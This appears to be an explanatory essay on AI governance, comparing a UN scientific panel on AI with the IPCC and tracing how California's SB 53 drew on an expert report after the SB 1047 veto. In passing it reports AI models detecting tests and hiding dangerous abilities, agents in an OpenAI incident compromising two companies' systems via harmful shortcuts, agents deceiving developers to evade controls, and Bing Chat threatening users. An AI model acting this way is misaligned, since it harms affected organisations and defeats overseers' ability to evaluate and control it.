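| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full reports | Five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Underlying theory | Well-tested physics, with gaps such as ice sheets | No established way to predict what new models will do |
| Evidence | Mostly published | Much of it held by companies |
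| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | No approval of findings |
| Scope | Climate change, its effects and responses to it | Seven domains, from child safety to security, but nothing military |

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The UN's AI panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three to eight times between annual reports and more than a thousand times over a six-year IPCC cycle.

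Publishing more often does not solve the problem of measurement. Climate scientists can extend the same temperature record year after year, but AI tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and the best models score almost perfectly on many older tests. Unlike the climate, AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and the panel warns that they might then hide dangerous abilities.

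The panel also has limited access to evidence. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Preliminary Report. They also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Nobody had the knowledge that was missing in the sea-level case, whereas some of the knowledge the AI panel lacks already exists but is not available to it. If all 40 members depend on the same disclosures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that agreement among ice-sheet models was. As a partial remedy, Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect company data and pass it on in anonymous form.

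Bommasani notes that IPCC summaries acquire a "perceived binding force" in climate negotiations once governments approve them. The panel's findings will lack that force because governments do not approve them line by line. But such approval would have let any government delay the text, including one that had voted against the panel's membership, and would have made a brief within two months almost impossible. The UN was probably right to forgo this approval in a field that changes so fast, although it gave up its main advantage over other possible hosts.

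The breadth of the subject also causes trouble, because the panel loosely defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which covers both general-purpose AI and single-task tools. Some of the clearest benefits in the report come from single-task tools, such as software that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The gravest risks come from general-purpose agents. A minister who weighs "the benefits of AI" against "the risks of AI" may therefore be comparing two different technologies, and could restrict one without losing the benefits of the other. The panel notes that the distinction matters, but its executive summary does not separate the two.

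Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided to reach consensus by pointing out that climate scientists "also vehemently disagreed" and reached consensus only through sustained effort. Early disagreement is a poor reason to give up, but climate scientists were studying one planet under known physical laws, and they still disagree about ice sheets after more than three decades. Disputes about what AI can do may narrow in a similar way, perhaps quickly, because new models arrive every few months. Observations seem less likely to settle disputes about how companies will behave or which harms deserve attention first.

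Bommasani also observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which a search for consensus tends to play down. The same paper suggests, more promisingly, that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

### Misaligned machines or careless companies

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object to both the panel's choice of subject and its conclusions. They argue that the agents in the OpenAI incident did what their developers had set them up to do. If a developer gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces the rules weakly, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. In their view, the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about machines. They also criticise the panel as opaque.

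The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Tucker and colleagues suggest. The panel called neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" in its press release, and a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control. Tucker and colleagues' strongest point is that a government can hold companies liable for damage without first deciding how likely human extinction is, so legislators who disagree about the extreme risks could still vote for the same law. The panel replies in the brief that liability raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for any one firm to pay. This last problem is worst for the disasters that experts disagree about.

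Critics also have reason to ask about panel members with ties to technology companies. These members know things that outsiders do not, and they have an interest in which risks the panel emphasises. It is less clear which risks they would want emphasised. Tucker and colleagues think that stories about startling machine behaviour help companies by making their products seem powerful. The note in Glenn's slides describes members with industry ties resisting the more hypothetical risks. Both accounts could be true of different companies. The note also describes resistance from academics, so a panel without company employees would probably still have disagreed.

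### Two reports with one chair

Similar warnings from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report would not be fully independent, because some of the same people contributed to both. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Four more panel members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 report, and Schölkopf is also listed in its second key update of November 2025. Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, also contributed to the 2025 report, although the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work.

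The panel also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurances of safety depend largely on the goodwill of developers. When both reports make these points, the minister is partly reading the same judgement twice.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the minister initially thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that experts are three times as likely to issue a warning if it is real. One warning raises the probability to 75%, and a second, independent warning raises it to 90%. If the second group merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%. Together, the two AI reports would raise it to somewhere between 75% and 90%, and closest to 75% on the points that the panel took from the earlier report.

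The UN report adds more where it covers different topics from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. For example, it describes machine translation errors in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. "Smallpox" has been translated as "syphilis", and patients have been told that they received intravenous insecticides when the original said antibiotics. The Safety Report is less likely to include such cases because it focuses more narrowly on emerging risks.

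A minister learns almost nothing new about loss of control from seeing Bengio's name on a second report. It would be more informative if the members who had resisted the subject now accepted what the panel wrote about it, but the disclaimer leaves each of them free to reject that paragraph.

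## California's frontier AI law: legislating from an expert report

In September 2025, California enacted a law regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law cites an expert report. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill for lack of evidence.

### The veto and the working group

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 1047 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill,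 while Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported it (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*). Bustamante gives the final Senate vote as 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, without explaining what such an analysis would contain. Senator Scott Wiener's office denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

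That same month, Newsom requested a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had criticised SB 1047, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes. Their working group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final version on 17 June.

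### Advice that did not depend on settling the dispute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of the risks largely on the 2025 International AI Safety Report. It separates harms with clear evidence, such as scams and privacy violations, from those where the evidence is incomplete but growing, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts, it notes, think the dangers in the second group are decades away, while others expect harm to society within months. Neither report identifies which experts hold each view or how many do.

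The working group treated the gaps in the evidence as a reason for measures that would fill them, without trying to decide who was right. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use. Some companies also threatened, in their terms of service, to ban outside researchers who tested their models. The group therefore supported more disclosure, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. This went further than an assessment report does, although the group endorsed no particular bill.

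Wiener amended a pending bill, SB 53, the month after the final report came out (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows some of the group's advice closely but departs from other parts.

| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
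|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose more about training data, safety, security, testing and use | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too |
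| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and people who report dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but protects only employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Outside evaluation | Independent assessment, and legal protection for outside researchers | Developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Who is covered | Avoid generic company-size thresholds, and do not use computing power alone | Models above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |

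The biggest departure from the working group's advice concerns outside evaluation. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual independent audits starting in 2030, explicitly to implement that advice. By September the audits had been dropped from the bill. The committee's later analysis lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with removing contractors from the whistleblower rules and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

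The definition of an incident also became narrower. The July version of the bill covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). The final law covers such access only if it results in death or injury, so a developer need not report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. An incident like the one the UN panel examined, in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at two companies, might not qualify either. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition to avoid too many trivial reports, but this one may exclude the near misses that experts who disagree about loss of control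 would most want to study.

### Influence and politics

The law's wording is good evidence that the report influenced it. The California Legislature credits the working group with "sound principles" and repeats several of them almost word for word. The report calls whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments" for transparency, but the corresponding sentence in the law leaves out third-party evaluations.

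SB 53's provision for future changes to its thresholds also borrows from the working group's report, though less obviously. The working group recommended asking how early a developer can tell whether a rule applies, how easily anyone can measure the relevant quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three points in the same order.

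But SB 1047 already contained a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, whistleblower protections, a requirement to publish safety documents and a plan for a public computing cluster, so the legislature did not need the working group to think of these. After the veto, Wiener would probably have written a milder bill anyway, and basing it on a report that Newsom had requested made it harder for him to reject. Newsom also had a political reason to sign, which was to offer other states a model while Congress had passed no comprehensive law (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes the signing statement).

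The companies' interests mattered too. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told legislators that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted further changes, and their letter quoted the working group's warning against company-size thresholds. Each side could quote the report, but legislators could still reject the parts that would lose them support. The legislature kept the revenue threshold, which the committee had introduced to spare start-ups.

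Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. The legislature concedes in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The main change was that the state required less of developers. Newsom accepted the imperfect threshold in a disclosure law after rejecting it in a bill that could have stopped a model's release.

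### How much proof a law needs

Researchers were already arguing about this question before the report. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 others wrote that any "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses. That standard guards against acting too early, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. The California working group's related advice to policymakers was to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines.

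Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

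Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for proof to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The California working group used the same two precedents. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly stressing doubt. Researchers working for the American oil industry's trade association had warned about rising temperatures and melting ice caps by 1968.

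These precedents support disclosure more strongly than they support restrictions. In both, companies knew things that the public did not, and a duty to publish would have helped. But the warnings in both cases proved right, and a fair test of early restrictions would also include warnings that proved wrong. Some commenters on the California draft asked for examples of policy failures. Others objected that AI companies already publish more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did.

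Casper and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 goals for regulators include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and commissioning independent risk assessments. In February 2025 they credited the United States with fully meeting only one, a national AI safety institute. SB 53 has since made several of these goals California law, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but not model registration or mandatory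 independent assessments.

Five months later, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., *Science*, 2025) argued that policy must help to generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that expert disagreement can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists to form a consensus, despite "striking divides" among AI researchers. This is close to Bommasani's proposal for a working group at NeurIPS, but policymakers can require reporting before such an effort succeeds.

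The two sides therefore agree that a government can justify rules that produce evidence even while experts disagree about the size of a risk. The agreement is less independent than it looks, since Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and eight of the 20 authors in *Science* had led, written or advised on the California report. It also would not have settled the fight over SB 1047, because that bill combined process rules, such as audits, with a substantive ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

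Casper and colleagues also criticised five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including Li, for not disclosing business interests in AI. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Such interests are a fair reason to read expert advice carefully, but they do not explain the weakest part of SB 53, its lack of audits. The working group that Li helped to lead supported independent evaluation, and the legislature removed the audits from the bill.

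### What the evidence costs

The invented example of the ten experts shows why disagreement can justify a reporting rule. A study that settled their dispute was worth up to €475 million. If all ten had given the same estimate, the study would have been worth nothing, because the minister would already have known whether to buy the safeguard. But a reporting rule is unlikely to settle the question. If it had a one in ten chance of doing so, it would be worth up to €47.5 million, which would not by itself justify a rule that cost companies and the state €100 million.

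Casper and colleagues call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks to society, but this will not persuade someone who thinks those risks are tiny. Their better argument is that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. Mandatory reporting can also be expensive for the government. The California working group cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though the group expects the benefits to be larger. SB 53 should cost far less because it covers few companies. The trade groups' more serious complaint was about security, since a state office that collects confidential assessments of dangerous models becomes a target for hackers.

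Choosing which models to regulate by a poor measure may do more harm than the paperwork the law requires. Computing power is easy to estimate before training, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it, and it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process rules because a company caught by mistake only has to fill in some forms. It is worse for a dangerous model to fall below the threshold, because the state then receives no mandatory reports on it and officials may assume it is safe. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can recommend changes annually, but only the legislature can make them.

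The safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company might promise as little as possible. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and may not deter a company from concealing information. Independent audits would have let outsiders check whether companies were doing so.

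California is due to begin publishing annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports from January 2027, providing the first official figures on how SB 53 has worked. A low incident count could mean that little went wrong, that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies failed to report. The working group warned that compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory. Outsiders will find it harder to tell which explanation is right because the summaries will combine the reports and remove companies' names.
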